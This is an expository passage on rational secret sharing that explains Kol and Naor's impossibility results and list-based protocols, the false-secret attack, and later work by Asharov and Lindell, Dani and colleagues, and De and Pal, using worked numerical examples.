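In larger groups, a player may learn the secret early and still be unable to keep it from the others. Kol and Naor therefore need a different argument, which changes the players' private random choices one player at a time. Suppose three players need all three shares, and each broadcasts its share if a private coin lands heads:

| Coins of players 1, 2 and 3 | Who knows the secret |
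|---|---|
| Tails, tails, tails | Nobody |
| Heads, tails, tails | Nobody |
| Heads, heads, tails | Player 3 |
| Heads, heads, heads | Everyone |

Each row changes one coin. After player 3's message in the last row, everyone knows the secret. Player 3 learns nothing from their own message, so they must already have known the secret in the row above.

The same reasoning applies to any protocol. Suppose we start with random choices that leave somebody ignorant of the secret, and switch the players one by one to choices that inform everyone. One player's switch must change the outcome from somebody being ignorant to everyone being informed, and that player must have known the secret even without switching. It must also have learned the secret in this round, because if it had known earlier, it would already be quitting, and its message would not depend on its random choices.

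So just before the switch, there is a transcript in which one player has just learned the secret and another still does not know it. Kol and Naor move to that transcript and count the combinations of a player and a set of shares for which that player does not yet know the secret. Each move removes at least one combination and leaves at least one, so with finitely many shares the path again ends at a revelation point.

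### What the theorem rules out

A revelation point does not by itself prevent a Nash equilibrium. The one-round 2-out-of-3 exchange is an equilibrium even though its empty transcript is a revelation point. Kol and Naor's further results say when a revelation point is fatal:

| Result | Players | Channel | Possible shares | What cannot exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 4.1 | Any number | Either | Finitely many | A linger-avoiding Nash equilibrium without a revelation point |
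| Corollary 4.2 | Any number | Either | Finitely many | A strict Nash equilibrium |
| Corollary 4.3 | Two | Either | Finitely many | Any Nash equilibrium |
| Claim 4.4 | Two | Non-simultaneous | Countably many, of any length | Any Nash equilibrium |

The first three results are stated for simultaneous broadcast. They also hold when players speak in turn, because each turn is like a simultaneous round in which all but one player send a blank message.

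To prove Corollary 4.2, suppose a strict equilibrium existed. It would be linger avoiding, because otherwise quitting earlier would do equally well. By Theorem 4.1, it would then have a revelation point, where each player does as well by staying silent as by following the protocol. In a strict equilibrium, this is possible only if the protocol already requires every player to be silent. But if everyone is certain to be silent, nobody learns anything in the next round, so everyone must have known the secret before it. This contradicts the definition of a revelation point.

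Corollary 4.3 does not need the linger-avoiding assumption, because two players in a Nash equilibrium have to learn the secret in the same round anyway. At the revelation point, one of them does better by pretending to hold a different share.

Corollary 4.2 means that no m-out-of-n secret sharing scheme with shares of bounded length has a strict equilibrium. Corollary 4.3 rules out even an ordinary Nash equilibrium in 2-out-of-n schemes, since any two players must be able to recover the secret without the others. Halpern and Teague tried to prove something close to this for two players in their mistaken Corollary 3.1. Kol and Naor's version does not rely on iterated deletion, unforgeable signatures or a requirement that players send their shares whole, but it excludes the online dealer that Halpern and Teague allowed.

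Claim 4.4 has the shortest proof. When players speak in turn, each learns only from the other's messages, so they cannot both learn the secret in the same round. Whoever learns it first can pretend to hold a different share. If the possible shares are countable, each can have a positive probability, so a successful deception can too. Longer shares make deception less likely but never impossible, so they do not produce an exact equilibrium for two players who speak in turn.

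Desmedt and Slinko (2019), in *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing*, prove a similar result for any number of players who speak in a fixed order. They show that no protocol is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it ends in finite time with somebody knowing the secret. The last speaker gives somebody the missing share and gets nothing back, so it prefers to stay silent. They present this as confirming Halpern and Teague's conjecture about networks with unlimited delays. However, they assume that the game stops as soon as one player learns the secret, so the last speaker cannot receive a reply. The argument also requires U−− to be below U−, since otherwise the last speaker loses nothing by speaking.

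### How an online dealer or private channels help

Protocols with an online dealer also have a round after which everyone knows the secret, but the players cannot tell in advance when it will come. They cannot narrow down a fixed list of possible shares, because the dealer keeps adding new ones.

Halpern and Teague's M(α) uses private channels, so the players see different messages and have no public history from which they could all recognise the decisive round. With only two players, a private channel is the same as a broadcast channel, so Corollary 4.3 and Claim 4.4 still apply.

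Claim 4.4 does not extend to groups of three or more players with private channels. For such groups, Dani, Movahedi and Saia (2012), in *Scalable Mechanisms for Rational Secret Sharing*, give an n-out-of-n protocol that is an exact Nash equilibrium even though players may wait to hear others before sending their own messages. The dealer leaves after handing out the shares. Players can still try to forge messages, but they gain nothing by it, because a player who has learned the secret cannot use a forgery to keep it from the others. The shares in this protocol have no maximum length, so it does not show that bounded shares are enough for these groups.

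### If small gains do not matter

All four results concern exact equilibria, so even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a profitable deception disqualifies a protocol. Suppose the dealer in the earlier example prepares 300 pairs instead of three, again giving each pair a one-in-ten chance of carrying the secret if no earlier pair does. The players reach the last pair with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, so planning to cheat there adds less than a trillionth to a player's expected payoff. Kol and Naor point out that capping the length of the shares in their own protocol has the same effect. The result is an ε-Nash equilibrium with bounded shares, but it is no longer worth following if play gets near the end, and players can reason backward from there.

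Small gains are also hard to avoid when players speak in turn. *Unconditionally Secure Rational Secret Sharing in Standard Communication Networks* describes a two-player protocol in which even a player with unlimited computing power can gain at most ε. This possible gain comes from the authentication codes, which a player might forge by luck, as the proof of Claim 4.4 suggests.

Kol and Naor also prove only that a revelation point exists. They note that there may be no efficient way to find it, so players with limited computing power might pass through one without noticing. Fuchsbauer and colleagues consider the exact version of strict equilibrium "overly conservative" because it rules out natural protocols that use cryptography. With a computational version, they need shares only slightly longer than the secret. Kol and Naor (2008) themselves gave up strictness for cryptographic protocols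 in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, calling it unsuitable there because it requires a unique best response. Their protocol in that paper works with any shares that players can authenticate.

Psomas and colleagues also ignore gains too improbable to notice when they define pseudo-equilibrium, but they prove that in a single fixed game with bounded payoffs, a pseudo-equilibrium is the same as a Nash equilibrium. Corollary 4.3 therefore still applies to two players with shares of one fixed length. Using pseudo-equilibrium makes a difference only for a family of games in which the shares or keys grow longer and the chance of a successful deception shrinks fast enough.

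### If the players are not rivals

The proofs for two players depend on each player wanting to keep the secret from the other. If neither cares whether the other learns it, both can announce their shares, which is a Nash equilibrium with bounded shares. This equilibrium is not strict, because a player who stayed silent would do equally well. Requiring strictness would therefore rule out an exchange that nobody has a reason to disrupt, which supports Kol and Naor's decision not to treat it as necessary.

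Desmedt and Slinko argue that rivalry depends on what the secret is for. Heirs who need a map to buried treasure are rivals, because each additional person who learns the location reduces everyone's portion, but members of a city council who must jointly unlock funds for a public project all benefit if enough of them take part. In their model, each member gains N if the project goes ahead and loses c by taking part. Suppose any two of three members can unlock the funds, N is 1 and c is 0.2. If exactly two take part, each of them gets 0.8 and would get 0 by withdrawing, while the third gets 1 and would get 0.8 by joining. Each would do worse by changing their choice, so a single round with ordinary bounded shares gives a strict equilibrium.

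Even people who are not rivals may need a reason to share information. In *Strategic information exchange*, Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2013) study two players who face unrelated decisions and each have information useful to the other. They find equilibria in which the players exchange as much information as they like, as long as the exchange is mutual and continues indefinitely.

*Quid pro quo* (Blume and Park, 2022) shows that two rivals may also take turns disclosing what they know bit by bit, even when one loses if the other learns the truth. A player may disclose something in the hope of a reply, or because it can learn from the rival's failure to act on what it has heard. This does not conflict with Claim 4.4, which concerns only protocols that end with both players knowing the secret.

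Kol and Naor also assume that players do not care when they learn the secret. They acknowledge that simpler solutions exist if the secret's value declines over time, but reject this approach because the payoffs it assumes for late rounds would be far from the players' real ones.

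## Kol and Naor's protocol with lists of unequal length

The impossibility proof covers only shares of bounded size, and Kol and Naor published it with a protocol whose shares can be any length. The dealer gives each player a list of possible secrets, then leaves. One player's list stops just before the true secret. Only that player can tell when the secret is about to appear, but they have nothing left to withhold. The players need simultaneous broadcast, but no private channels and no cryptography that a fast enough computer could break.

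### A short list and a long one

For 2-out-of-2 sharing, the dealer first draws two random numbers, ℓ and d, from a geometric distribution with average 1/β, which counts the attempts needed to get one success when each attempt succeeds with probability β. The dealer then writes a list of ℓ + d − 1 possible secrets, with the true one in place ℓ and random decoys everywhere else. One player, chosen at random, receives the whole list, and the other receives the first ℓ − 1 entries. The dealer does not tell the players who has which list.

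In Kol and Naor's example, the possible secrets are the numbers 1 to 10, the true one is 7, ℓ is 5 and d is 3. The long list therefore has seven entries and the short one has four. With decoys made up for illustration, the lists might be:

| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long list | 3 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Short list | 3 | 8 | 3 | 10 | | | |

In each iteration, both players broadcast their next entry simultaneously, and a player whose list has ended stays silent. Both broadcast 3, then 8, then 3, then 10. In iteration 5, the player with the longer list broadcasts 7 and the other broadcasts nothing. The first entry that only one player broadcasts is the secret, so both learn that it is 7 and stop.

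The players never use entries 6 and 7, which keep the long player from knowing where the secret is. If the long list always had one more entry than the short one, a player reaching the end of its list would know that either this entry or the next was the secret, with nearly equal odds. Staying silent would then succeed about half the time, well above the threshold of 1/4 in the running example. Choosing d at random reduces that chance to β.

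A player who goes silent too early does not learn the secret. Its partner mistakes the silence for the end of a short list, accepts the current entry as the secret and leaves. In iteration 3, for example, the partner would leave believing the secret was 3. Asharov and Lindell write that players with simultaneous channels cannot be misled this way, but they can be under Kol and Naor's instructions for two players. This matters only if a player gains by misleading its partner, and Kol and Naor assume that doing so is never worth more than learning the secret.

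### Hiding the moment to speak

The short player knows after iteration 4 that the next iteration is definitive. Instead of staying silent, it could broadcast a made-up entry. If it picks 7, which it does one time in ten, the long player thinks both lists are still going and does not realise that 7 is the secret. The short player hears the 7 whatever it broadcasts, so it loses nothing by trying.

Kol and Naor prevent this by dividing every iteration into stages. The dealer draws the number of stages from the same geometric distribution, separately for each iteration, and writes it next to the entry. The players broadcast only in the last stage.

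Suppose iteration 5 has three stages. The long player sees this on its list, so it waits for two stages and broadcasts in the third. The short player has no entry for iteration 5 and cannot tell when to broadcast, because however many stages have passed, the chance that the current one is the last is β. If it broadcasts in the first or second stage, the long player knows that someone has cheated and quits before broadcasting anything.

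Therefore, only the short player knows that the iteration is definitive, and only the long player knows how many stages it has.

### Stopping players from reading ahead

A player who can read its whole list may learn too much about the secret. Kol and Naor give the example of a list in which most of the later entries happen to be the same, which makes the secret easy to guess. Even an ordinary list reveals some information about the secret, because the long list always contains it, and this would break the basic rule of secret sharing.

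The dealer therefore hides each entry by adding a random number, called a mask, and splits every mask between the players by Shamir's method. When the players broadcast an entry, they also broadcast their shares of the next entry's mask. An extra cell at the start of each list holds the shares of the first mask. A player can then read one entry ahead but no further.

With ten possible secrets, the arithmetic can be modulo 11. Suppose the mask for iteration 5 is 9:

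1. The dealer adds the mask to the secret, and 7 + 9 = 16 is 5 modulo 11. The long list shows 5 in place of 7.
2. The dealer splits the mask with the line 9 + 4x, so player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 6.
3. In iteration 4, the players broadcast these shares along with their fourth entries. Both work out that the mask is 2 × 2 − 6 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11.
4. The long player subtracts 9 from 5 and gets 7. It now knows that its next entry is 7, but not that 7 is the secret.
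5. In iteration 5, the long player broadcasts the 5. The short player subtracts the mask and also gets 7.

### Catching forged messages

Masks give players a new way to cheat. Suppose player 1 has the short list and is about to broadcast its fourth and last entry. Player 1 is nearly sure that the next iteration will be definitive. If it broadcasts a mask share of 3 instead of 2, player 2 calculates the mask as 2 × 3 − 6 = 0. In iteration 5, player 2 subtracts 0 from 5 and concludes that the secret is 5, while player 1 subtracts the correct mask and gets the correct secret, 7.

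To prevent this, the dealer adds essentially the same check as in Abraham and colleagues' protocol with a mediator. The sender must broadcast a random number, called a tag, with each message, and the receiver tests whether the tag matches the message.

With arithmetic modulo 11, a forgery would pass one time in ten. Kol and Naor make the tags long enough that a forgery passes with probability at most β. For β = 0.05, a prime modulus of 23 is enough.

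The short player has no check values for iteration 5, because its list has ended, so the long player could lie about the final entry without being caught. But the long player does not know that a lie would work in this iteration. In any earlier iteration, the short player would almost certainly detect the lie and quit, so lying is much the same gamble as staying silent.

### Larger groups

In m-out-of-n sharing, the dealer gives one random player the short list and all the others the long one. The dealer also splits the masks so that any m players can recover them.

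The players can no longer rely on silence to identify the secret, because the short player may not turn up. In 2-out-of-3 sharing with the example lists, two long players would both broadcast 7 in iteration 5 and carry on. The dealer therefore adds an indicator bit to each entry, which is 1 for the definitive iteration and 0 for the others, and splits the bit into m-out-of-n shares. The players broadcast these shares with their entries, so m long players can tell after each iteration whether it was definitive. If exactly m players turn up and one of them has the short list, the long players have only m − 1 indicator shares for the definitive iteration, but they can tell from the short player's silence that it was definitive.

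Kol and Naor point out that, even with an indicator, the players can't all have the long list, because they would then all know the maximum length of the game and could cheat in the last iteration. In the example, anyone who reached iteration 7 would know that the seventh entry was the secret.

### Why cheating does not pay

Let D be the probability of the most likely secret and c the aborting threshold of the player most tempted to cheat. Kol and Naor prove in Theorem 5.2 that if D is less than c and β is small enough, the protocol is a strict Nash equilibrium for every m from 2 to n. They again compare it only with strategies in which players quit once they know the secret. The equilibrium is also everlasting, meaning the protocol is still worth following after any history it can produce.

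The theorem assumes only that players prefer learning the secret to not learning it. Players who do not care whether others learn the secret also do worse by deviating, because they risk not learning it themselves.

The condition on D makes cooperating better than guessing at the start. With ten equally likely secrets and the example payoffs, D is 0.1 and c is 0.25. Because the decoys are random, non-definitive iterations reveal nothing about the secret, so the calculation stays the same however many iterations have passed. Kol and Naor then consider players whose lists have ended separately from players who still have entries.

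A player whose list has ended knows that it is the short player. If it deviates, it can succeed only if the current stage happens to be the last, which has probability β, or if it guesses the secret. Deviating does not pay as long as

β + (1 − β)D < c.

In the running example, this requires β to be below 1/6.

A player with entries left does not know which list it has. Suppose there are two players, all secrets are equally likely, and a player with k entries has reached iteration t. Leaving out the one-half chance of getting either list, which cancels, the possibilities are:

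- The player has the long list and the current entry is the secret. Then ℓ = t and d = k − t + 1, which has probability β(1 − β)ᵗ⁻¹ × β(1 − β)ᵏ⁻ᵗ = β²(1 − β)ᵏ⁻¹.
- The player has the long list and the secret comes later. Each of the k − t remaining places has the same probability, β²(1 − β)ᵏ⁻¹.
- The player has the short list. Then ℓ = k + 1, which has probability β(1 − β)ᵏ.

Dividing the probability of the first possibility by the total gives the chance that the current iteration is definitive:

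p = β / (1 + (k − t)β).

This probability is never more than β. A player on the last entry of its list thinks it almost certainly has the short list, in which case the secret is still to come. A player at the start of a list with very many entries probably has the long list, but the secret could then be any of those entries. At β = 0.05, a player starting on a list of 100 entries is 84% sure that it has the long list, but the chance that the first entry is the secret is only 0.8%.

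A player who deviates with entries left can succeed in three ways. The current iteration may be definitive, a forgery may pass the check, or the player may guess the secret. The current entry is a slightly better guess than other values because it may be the real one, so a guess is right with probability at most D + p. Deviating does not pay if the sum of these chances is below c:

2p + β + D < c.

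### How small β has to be

To cover groups of any size and secrets that are not equally likely, Kol and Naor replace p with a simple upper limit, znβ/(1 − β), where z is the number of possible secrets. They conclude that the protocol works for any β below

β₀ = (c − D) / ((c − D) + 2zn + 1).

In the running example with two players and ten secrets, β₀ is 0.15/41.15, or about 0.0036. The players need an average of 1/β iterations with 1/β stages each, so they would take about 75,000 rounds.

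This bound is sufficient but much stricter than necessary here. Because p is at most β for two players and equally likely secrets, the condition becomes 3β + 0.1 < 0.25. Any β below 0.05 satisfies it, which reduces the expected time to about 400 rounds. The condition is still stricter than necessary because it counts p twice. At β = 0.05, a player who stays silent on its last entry learns the secret 5% of the time and guesses it in at most another 9.5% of cases. Silence is therefore worth at most 0.58 on average, compared with 1 for cooperating.

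The gap is much wider for larger sets of secrets. With a million equally likely secrets, the formula for β₀ implies over 250 trillion rounds, although about 144 would be enough.

The number of possible secrets matters when some are more likely than others. Kol and Naor draw decoys uniformly, so a player who sees a likely secret in its list has more reason to think it is the real one. Suppose there are 1,000 possible secrets and one of them has a probability of 0.1. At β = 0.05, a player who finds that value at the end of its list can be 84% sure that it is the secret. To reduce this confidence, the players would need a much smaller β, or a dealer who drew the decoys from the same distribution as the secret.

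### What it costs to let the dealer leave

The table gives the expected number of rounds for two players when the secret is too long to guess, with U = 1 and U− = 0. The limits on β come from the condition 3β < c. The last column gives the expected number of rounds for Gordon and Katz's decoy protocol with an online dealer, including the rounds for dealing and checking.

| U+ | c | β must be below | Lists: rounds | Decoys: rounds |
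|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 144 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 900 | 30 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0033 | 90,000 | 300 |

The complexity of the list protocol grows as 1/c², compared with 1/c for decoys, because the dealer must hide both the definitive iteration and its last stage.

The designer must again know roughly how much the players gain by cheating. Kol and Naor argue that every protocol has this limitation. If the expected running time did not depend on the payoffs, a player who cared enough about being the only one to know the secret would do better to guess which round is last and cheat in it. Asharov and Lindell later proved a precise version of this claim for two players.

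The protocol takes longer with more players. Only one player has the short list, so as n grows, each player becomes more confident that it has a long one. For small β, the chance that a player's last entry is the secret is close to (n − 1)β. With ten players and ten equally likely secrets, the condition 2p + β + D < c requires β to be below about 0.0084, and the expected time rises from 400 rounds to about 14,000.

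Dani and colleagues adapt the lists for large groups in which every share is needed. They give about half the players short lists and arrange the players in a tree, where each communicates only with its neighbours over private channels. The expected time and the number of bits each player sends then grow only logarithmically with the number of players.

### Lists with no maximum length

The lists are always finite, but they have no maximum length. At β = 0.05, the short list has 19 entries on average and the long one has 39, but about one deal in 2,500 produces a long list of at least 200 entries. Fuchsbauer and colleagues do not consider the lack of a maximum a significant problem in itself, but they object that it causes difficulties when players use secret sharing as a step in jointly computing some other function. A secure computation that issues the shares would normally have to fix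 the size of its outputs in advance.

The dealer could cut the lists off at some length T and add the true secret at the end. Kol and Naor describe this for their version in which players speak in turn, but it has a similar effect here. At β = 0.05, fewer than one game in a million lasts more than 270 iterations, so with T = 270, a player gains almost nothing on average by planning to cheat at the cut-off.

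However, the protocol now has a known last round, so it is no longer everlasting. If two players reach the end of lists that the dealer has cut, both know that the next entry is the secret, and both prefer to withhold it. Players can therefore reason backward from the cut-off to the first iteration.

### Players who compare their lists

A short player and a long player who collude can find the definitive iteration before the game starts by comparing the lengths of their lists. Suppose three players need all three shares, player 1 has the four-entry list, and players 2 and 3 have the seven-entry one. Players 1 and 2 know that the secret is in place 5. They cooperate until iteration 4, when player 3 broadcasts its share of the next mask and players 1 and 2 withhold theirs. Players 1 and 2 now have all three shares of the mask and can unmask player 2's fifth entry. Player 3 has only its own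 share, so it learns nothing about the secret.

Two players chosen at random from the three include the one with the short list two times out of three. Even if both have long lists, they benefit from comparing them, because they learn that player 3 has the short one and that the secret is equally likely to be in any of the seven places. If they reach iteration 5, three places remain, and the chance that the current one holds the secret is 1/3. This is above the threshold of 1/4, so they do better to stay silent.

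The decoy protocol with an online dealer does not have this weakness. Kol and Naor left open how to design a good everlasting protocol that also withstands coalitions. Fuchsbauer and colleagues later designed a protocol that resists m − 1 colluders without an online dealer, but only if the players have limited computing power.

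## Kol and Naor's protocol for players who speak in turn, and the false-secret attack

The list protocol, in which one player's list of possible secrets stops just before the true one, needs simultaneous broadcast. Kol and Naor adapted it for players who speak one at a time. The adapted version is only an ε-Nash equilibrium, which their Claim 4.4 shows is unavoidable for two players. It also lets a player trick its partner into accepting a false secret.

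### Why the speaking order has to change

In the earlier example, the secret is 7 and sits in fifth place. Player 1 has the seven-entry list and player 2 has the four-entry one. Suppose player 2 always speaks first. In iteration 5 it has nothing to send, so it stays silent. Player 1 can already read its own fifth entry, realises from the silence that this entry is the secret, and leaves without speaking. Player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 0.

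The short player must therefore speak last in the definitive iteration. But if player 2 always spoke last, player 1 would know from the start that it had the long list. Player 1 would then do better to keep quiet in iteration 5, for the same reason that two long players would if they compared their lists.

Kol and Naor's solution is for the dealer to draw a new speaking order at random for every iteration. Whoever comes last in the definitive iteration gets the short list. The dealer masks each order together with that iteration's entry, so players can read the order only one iteration ahead. The example might now look like this:

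| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's list | 3 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Player 2's list | 3 | 8 | 3 | 10 | | | |
| Speaks first | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In iteration 5, player 1 speaks first and broadcasts its entry without knowing that the entry is the secret. Player 2 unmasks the entry and reads 7. Its own list has ended, so it knows that 7 is the secret. Player 2 then stays silent, and player 1 learns this from the silence.

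A player who speaks second and still has an entry to send knows that the current iteration is not definitive, because the last speaker in the definitive iteration has no entry. Only the first speaker has to guess. If all secrets are equally likely and the first speaker is at iteration t of a list with k entries, the chance that the iteration is definitive is

p = 2β / (1 + β + (k − t)β).

This is at most 2β, about twice the limit in the simultaneous version. If β is small enough, the first speaker still does worse on average by staying silent.

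### Why a small gain remains

The short player is tempted instead to fake an extra list entry. In iteration 5, player 2 already knows the secret when its turn comes. If it could broadcast a convincing fifth entry, player 1 would think that neither list had ended, and player 2 could leave as the only one who knew the secret.

The hidden stages that prevent this in the simultaneous version are useless when the long player speaks first. Its message reveals that the moment has come. Kol and Naor therefore drop these stages and rely on the tags alone. Player 2 has no tag for iteration 5, so it would have to guess one.

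Player 2 loses nothing by guessing wrong. Player 1 treats an invalid message like silence and leaves with the current entry, so both players still learn the secret. Trying to forge an entry is therefore always slightly better than following the protocol, and the equilibrium cannot be exact.

Longer tags make the gain as small as the designer likes. If Umax is the highest payoff any player can get, Kol and Naor choose tags that a forger can guess with probability at most ε/Umax, which limits the gain to ε. Umax is 4 with the example payoffs, so an ε of one thousandth allows a forgery to succeed with probability at most 1 in 4,000, which requires tags of about 12 bits. For an ε of one millionth, 22 bits are enough.

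By Theorem 6.1, the protocol is an ε-Nash equilibrium for every m from 2 to n if no secret is too easy to guess and β is small enough. It remains one after any history the protocol can produce. Even in iteration 5, player 2, who already has the secret, expects to gain at most ε by cheating. If the lists were cut off at a fixed length, a player who reached the end could gain 3.

### Fewer rounds, but more messages in large groups

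Without stages, the protocol needs an average of 1/β iterations of n turns each. For two players, we can compare the two versions by requiring in both that twice the chance of hitting the definitive iteration plus the chance of a forgery be below c. In the turn-taking version, this cautious condition becomes 5β < c if the secret is too long to guess. The table shows the expected numbers at these limits, with U = 1 and U− = 0.

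| U+ | c | Simultaneous: rounds | In turn: single messages or silences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 144 | 40 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 900 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 90,000 | 1,000 |

Kol and Naor's protocol for players who speak in turn is faster, despite using a weaker channel, because they accept that a player might gain slightly by deviating and they no longer need to hide when to speak.

The protocol needs more turns and messages as the group grows. With 1,000 players, one iteration takes 1,000 turns. If the players have only private channels, each must also send its message separately to the other 999. Running the protocol among a few representatives would reduce the number of turns and messages, but Dani and colleagues point out that this would make bribery easier.

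In their own protocol, players talk only to their neighbours in a tree that branches in two at each junction. Every player occupies a leaf, and most also occupy a junction. In each iteration, the dealer's instructions assign the players to new random positions. Messages travel from the leaves to the root, where the players decode the result, and then back down. The short players are those directly above the leaves in the definitive iteration. A tree for 1,000 players is about ten levels deep, so an iteration takes roughly 20 steps instead of 1,000.

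This protocol is an exact equilibrium for three or more players. An earlier version by the same authors was only an ε-Nash equilibrium and was not everlasting, because there was a small probability that players could recognise a situation in which they would gain by deviating.

The exact protocol requires every player to take part. If 1,000 players each have a handful of neighbours and only 50 turn up, some of those 50 may hear from nobody. Dani and colleagues offer a looser guarantee for groups with absent players. The designer picks a fraction and a margin, say one half and 5 percentage points. If at least 55% of the players are present, they all learn the secret, and if at most 45% are, they cannot recover it. Between those figures there is no guarantee. The protocol can also fail with a small probability, and it assumes that who turns up does not depend on the dealer's random choices.

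### Making a rival believe a decoy

As in the simultaneous version, a player who stops speaking early can make its partner accept the wrong secret. If player 2 says nothing after player 1 broadcasts 8 in iteration 2, player 1 leaves believing the secret is 8.

Player 2 knows that 8 is a decoy, because it still has an entry for iteration 2. It can choose which decoy player 1 will believe. Suppose the numbers are prices and player 2 wants player 1 to pay too much. Player 2 could wait for a decoy higher than 8, then stay silent in iteration 4 so that player 1 believes the secret is 10. Waiting is safe, because if the secret comes up first, player 2 learns it and gets the usual payoff of 1. Player 1 could do the same to player 2 in iterations 1 and 3, when player 2 speaks first.

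With ten possible secrets, a random decoy matches the true secret one time in ten, so the trick works 90% of the time. If Uf, the payoff for misleading the other player without learning the secret, is 2, then silence has an average payoff of 1.8, compared with 1 for cooperating. Silence is better than cooperating whenever Uf is above about 1.1.

Kol and Naor acknowledge in Note 6.2 that a malicious player could make the others accept a wrong value by leaving early, but they add that such a player would not learn the secret. They assume that players value learning the secret above everything else, so no rational player would do this. Dani and colleagues make the same assumption.

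Asharov and Lindell reply that a player may gain more from a rival's mistake than from learning the secret. For example, a rival that acts on false information could damage its own reputation, which would benefit its competitors. This objection seems fair, because the theory assumes that players want to keep others from learning the secret, and it would be odd if none of them ever cared more about harming a rival than about learning the secret.

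In the simultaneous version, a player who falls silent cannot be sure that the current entry is a decoy. With simultaneous channels, the designer can also prevent the false-secret attack altogether. In Gordon and Katz's protocol, everyone can recognise a decoy, so a player whose partner falls silent ends up with nothing rather than a false secret.

The list protocol cannot use that rule. If player 1 accepted nothing after a silence, player 2 could learn the secret in iteration 5 and leave player 1 without it. Treating silence as the end of a list makes the protocol fair but also makes the false-secret attack possible. When more than m players take part, the others can check a silence against their shares of the indicator bit, so silence is unavoidably ambiguous only with exactly m players.

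### Why no two-player protocol works for every Uf

Asharov and Lindell prove in Theorem 4.6 that this conflict affects every two-player protocol without simultaneous channels. If both players would rather be the only one to learn the secret, no such protocol is fair for all values of Uf. A protocol is fair here if both players learn the secret when they follow it and neither can gain more than a negligible amount by deviating. A negligible amount shrinks faster than any power of 1/k as the security parameter k (for example, the length of a key) grows. The theorem covers protocols whose expected number of rounds grows no faster than some power of k.

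The proof first shows that a protocol that works for every Uf must be correct, meaning that a player who follows it outputs either the true secret or nothing. Suppose a trick makes the other player accept a false secret once in 1,000 attempts. If Uf is 2,000, the trick is worth at least 2 on average, so a player will prefer it to cooperating. The same argument rules out any trick whose chance of success is more than negligible.

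Now consider what each player would output if the other quit at a given moment. Call this the player's default output. Correctness means that it is always either the secret or nothing, apart from a negligible chance of error. At the start both defaults are nothing, and at the end both are the secret. Since only one player speaks at a time, each message can change only the listener's default. The end of a game might look like this:

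| Latest message from | Player 1's default | Player 2's default |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Player 2 | The secret | Nothing |
| Player 1 | The secret | The secret |

One player's default must become the secret before the other's does. In the table, that is player 1, after player 2's last message.

Each player can therefore follow the protocol but work out its default after every message, and quit as soon as the default is no longer nothing. If this player gets the secret first, it alone learns the secret and gets U+. If the other player was first, quitting does no harm, because both already have the secret and get U. At least one player must be first at least half the time. With the example payoffs, that player expects at least ½ × 4 + ½ × 1 = 2.5 from this strategy, compared with 1 from cooperating, so the protocol is not an equilibrium.

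Kol and Naor's protocol avoids this attack by hiding the secret among default outputs that are usually false, which a correct protocol cannot do. Player 1's default is 8 in iteration 2, 10 in iteration 4 and 7 in iteration 5, and nothing marks the 7 as different.

The theorem does not rule out a protocol designed for a particular Uf. It also does not cover larger groups, and it assumes that players have enough time between messages to compute their default outputs.

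### A repair for a known Uf

A designer who knows Uf can deter the attack with Asharov and Lindell's method, which adds iterations that the first speaker knows to be fake. The second speaker cannot tell them from ordinary decoy iterations. If the second speaker cheats by falling silent in one of them, the first speaker recognises the cheating and outputs nothing, so the second speaker gets U− instead of Uf.

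Let α be the fraction of decoy iterations that the first speaker knows to be fake. Ignoring lucky guesses, falling silent does not pay as long as

(1 − α)Uf + αU− < U.

With U = 1 and U− = 0, α must be above 1 − 1/Uf. More than half of the decoy iterations must therefore be of the new kind if Uf is 2, and more than nine tenths if Uf is 10. Adding these iterations makes the protocol roughly Uf times as long. At the limit for U+ = 4, the expected length rises from 40 turns to about 80 if Uf is 2 and about 400 if Uf is 10.

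The repair fails if the designer underestimates Uf. With α = 0.6, which is more than enough for a Uf of 2, a player whose Uf is actually 10 can expect a payoff of 4 from falling silent. No α below 1 is safe for every Uf, which is consistent with Theorem 4.6.

### De and Pal's protocol with a checking share

De and Pal's *Achieving Correctness in Fair Rational Secret Sharing* (2013) proposes a two-player protocol that they say works for every value of Uf without simultaneous channels. They argue that Uf is harder to estimate than the other payoffs, because people understand the value of knowing a secret better than the value of a rival's mistake. Their protocol still depends on U+, U and U−.

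The dealer picks a random number r, which the players do not know, and splits the secret by Shamir's method so that r shares are needed to recover it. The dealer makes r + 1 shares and gives both players the same one as a checking share. The players then recover the other r shares together, one per round.

With r = 2, the dealer might use the line from the first example, 7 + 3x modulo 11. The players' shares are then 10 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, and the checking share is 5 at x = 3:

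1. After round 1, the players have only the value 10. If one share were enough, the polynomial would be the constant 10, but the checking share is 5. They therefore need more shares.
2. After round 2, they also have the value 2. The line through both points is 7 + 3x, which gives 16, or 5 modulo 11, at x = 3. This matches the checking share, so the secret is 7.

A player whose partner quits early can now check whether it has the secret, and output nothing if it doesn't. An insufficient set of shares can match the checking share by chance, but this is very unlikely if the prime is large. Misleading a partner is therefore practically impossible, however high Uf is.

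On its own, the checking share would make the protocol unfair for the reason given in the proof of Theorem 4.6. The second speaker could test for the secret as soon as it heard the first speaker's message, and quit if the test succeeded. De and Pal prevent this with time-delayed encryption, a method from Lysyanskaya and Segal that makes a message slow to decrypt. The dealer encrypts every share except the checking share, then splits each encrypted share into two parts, one for each player. In each round, the players exchange parts and can reassemble the encrypted share, but the second speaker must reply before it has time to decrypt the share.

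De and Pal's assumptions differ here from those of Theorem 4.6, which lets players do any feasible amount of computing between messages. De and Pal give every round a deadline, and the players must agree on limits for network delays, clock drift and how fast each player can compute. A player then cannot work out its default output in time to act on it. The delay in effect recreates a simultaneous channel, because the second speaker receives the first speaker's message but must act before knowing what it contains. The protocol would therefore not contradict the theorem even if it worked as claimed.

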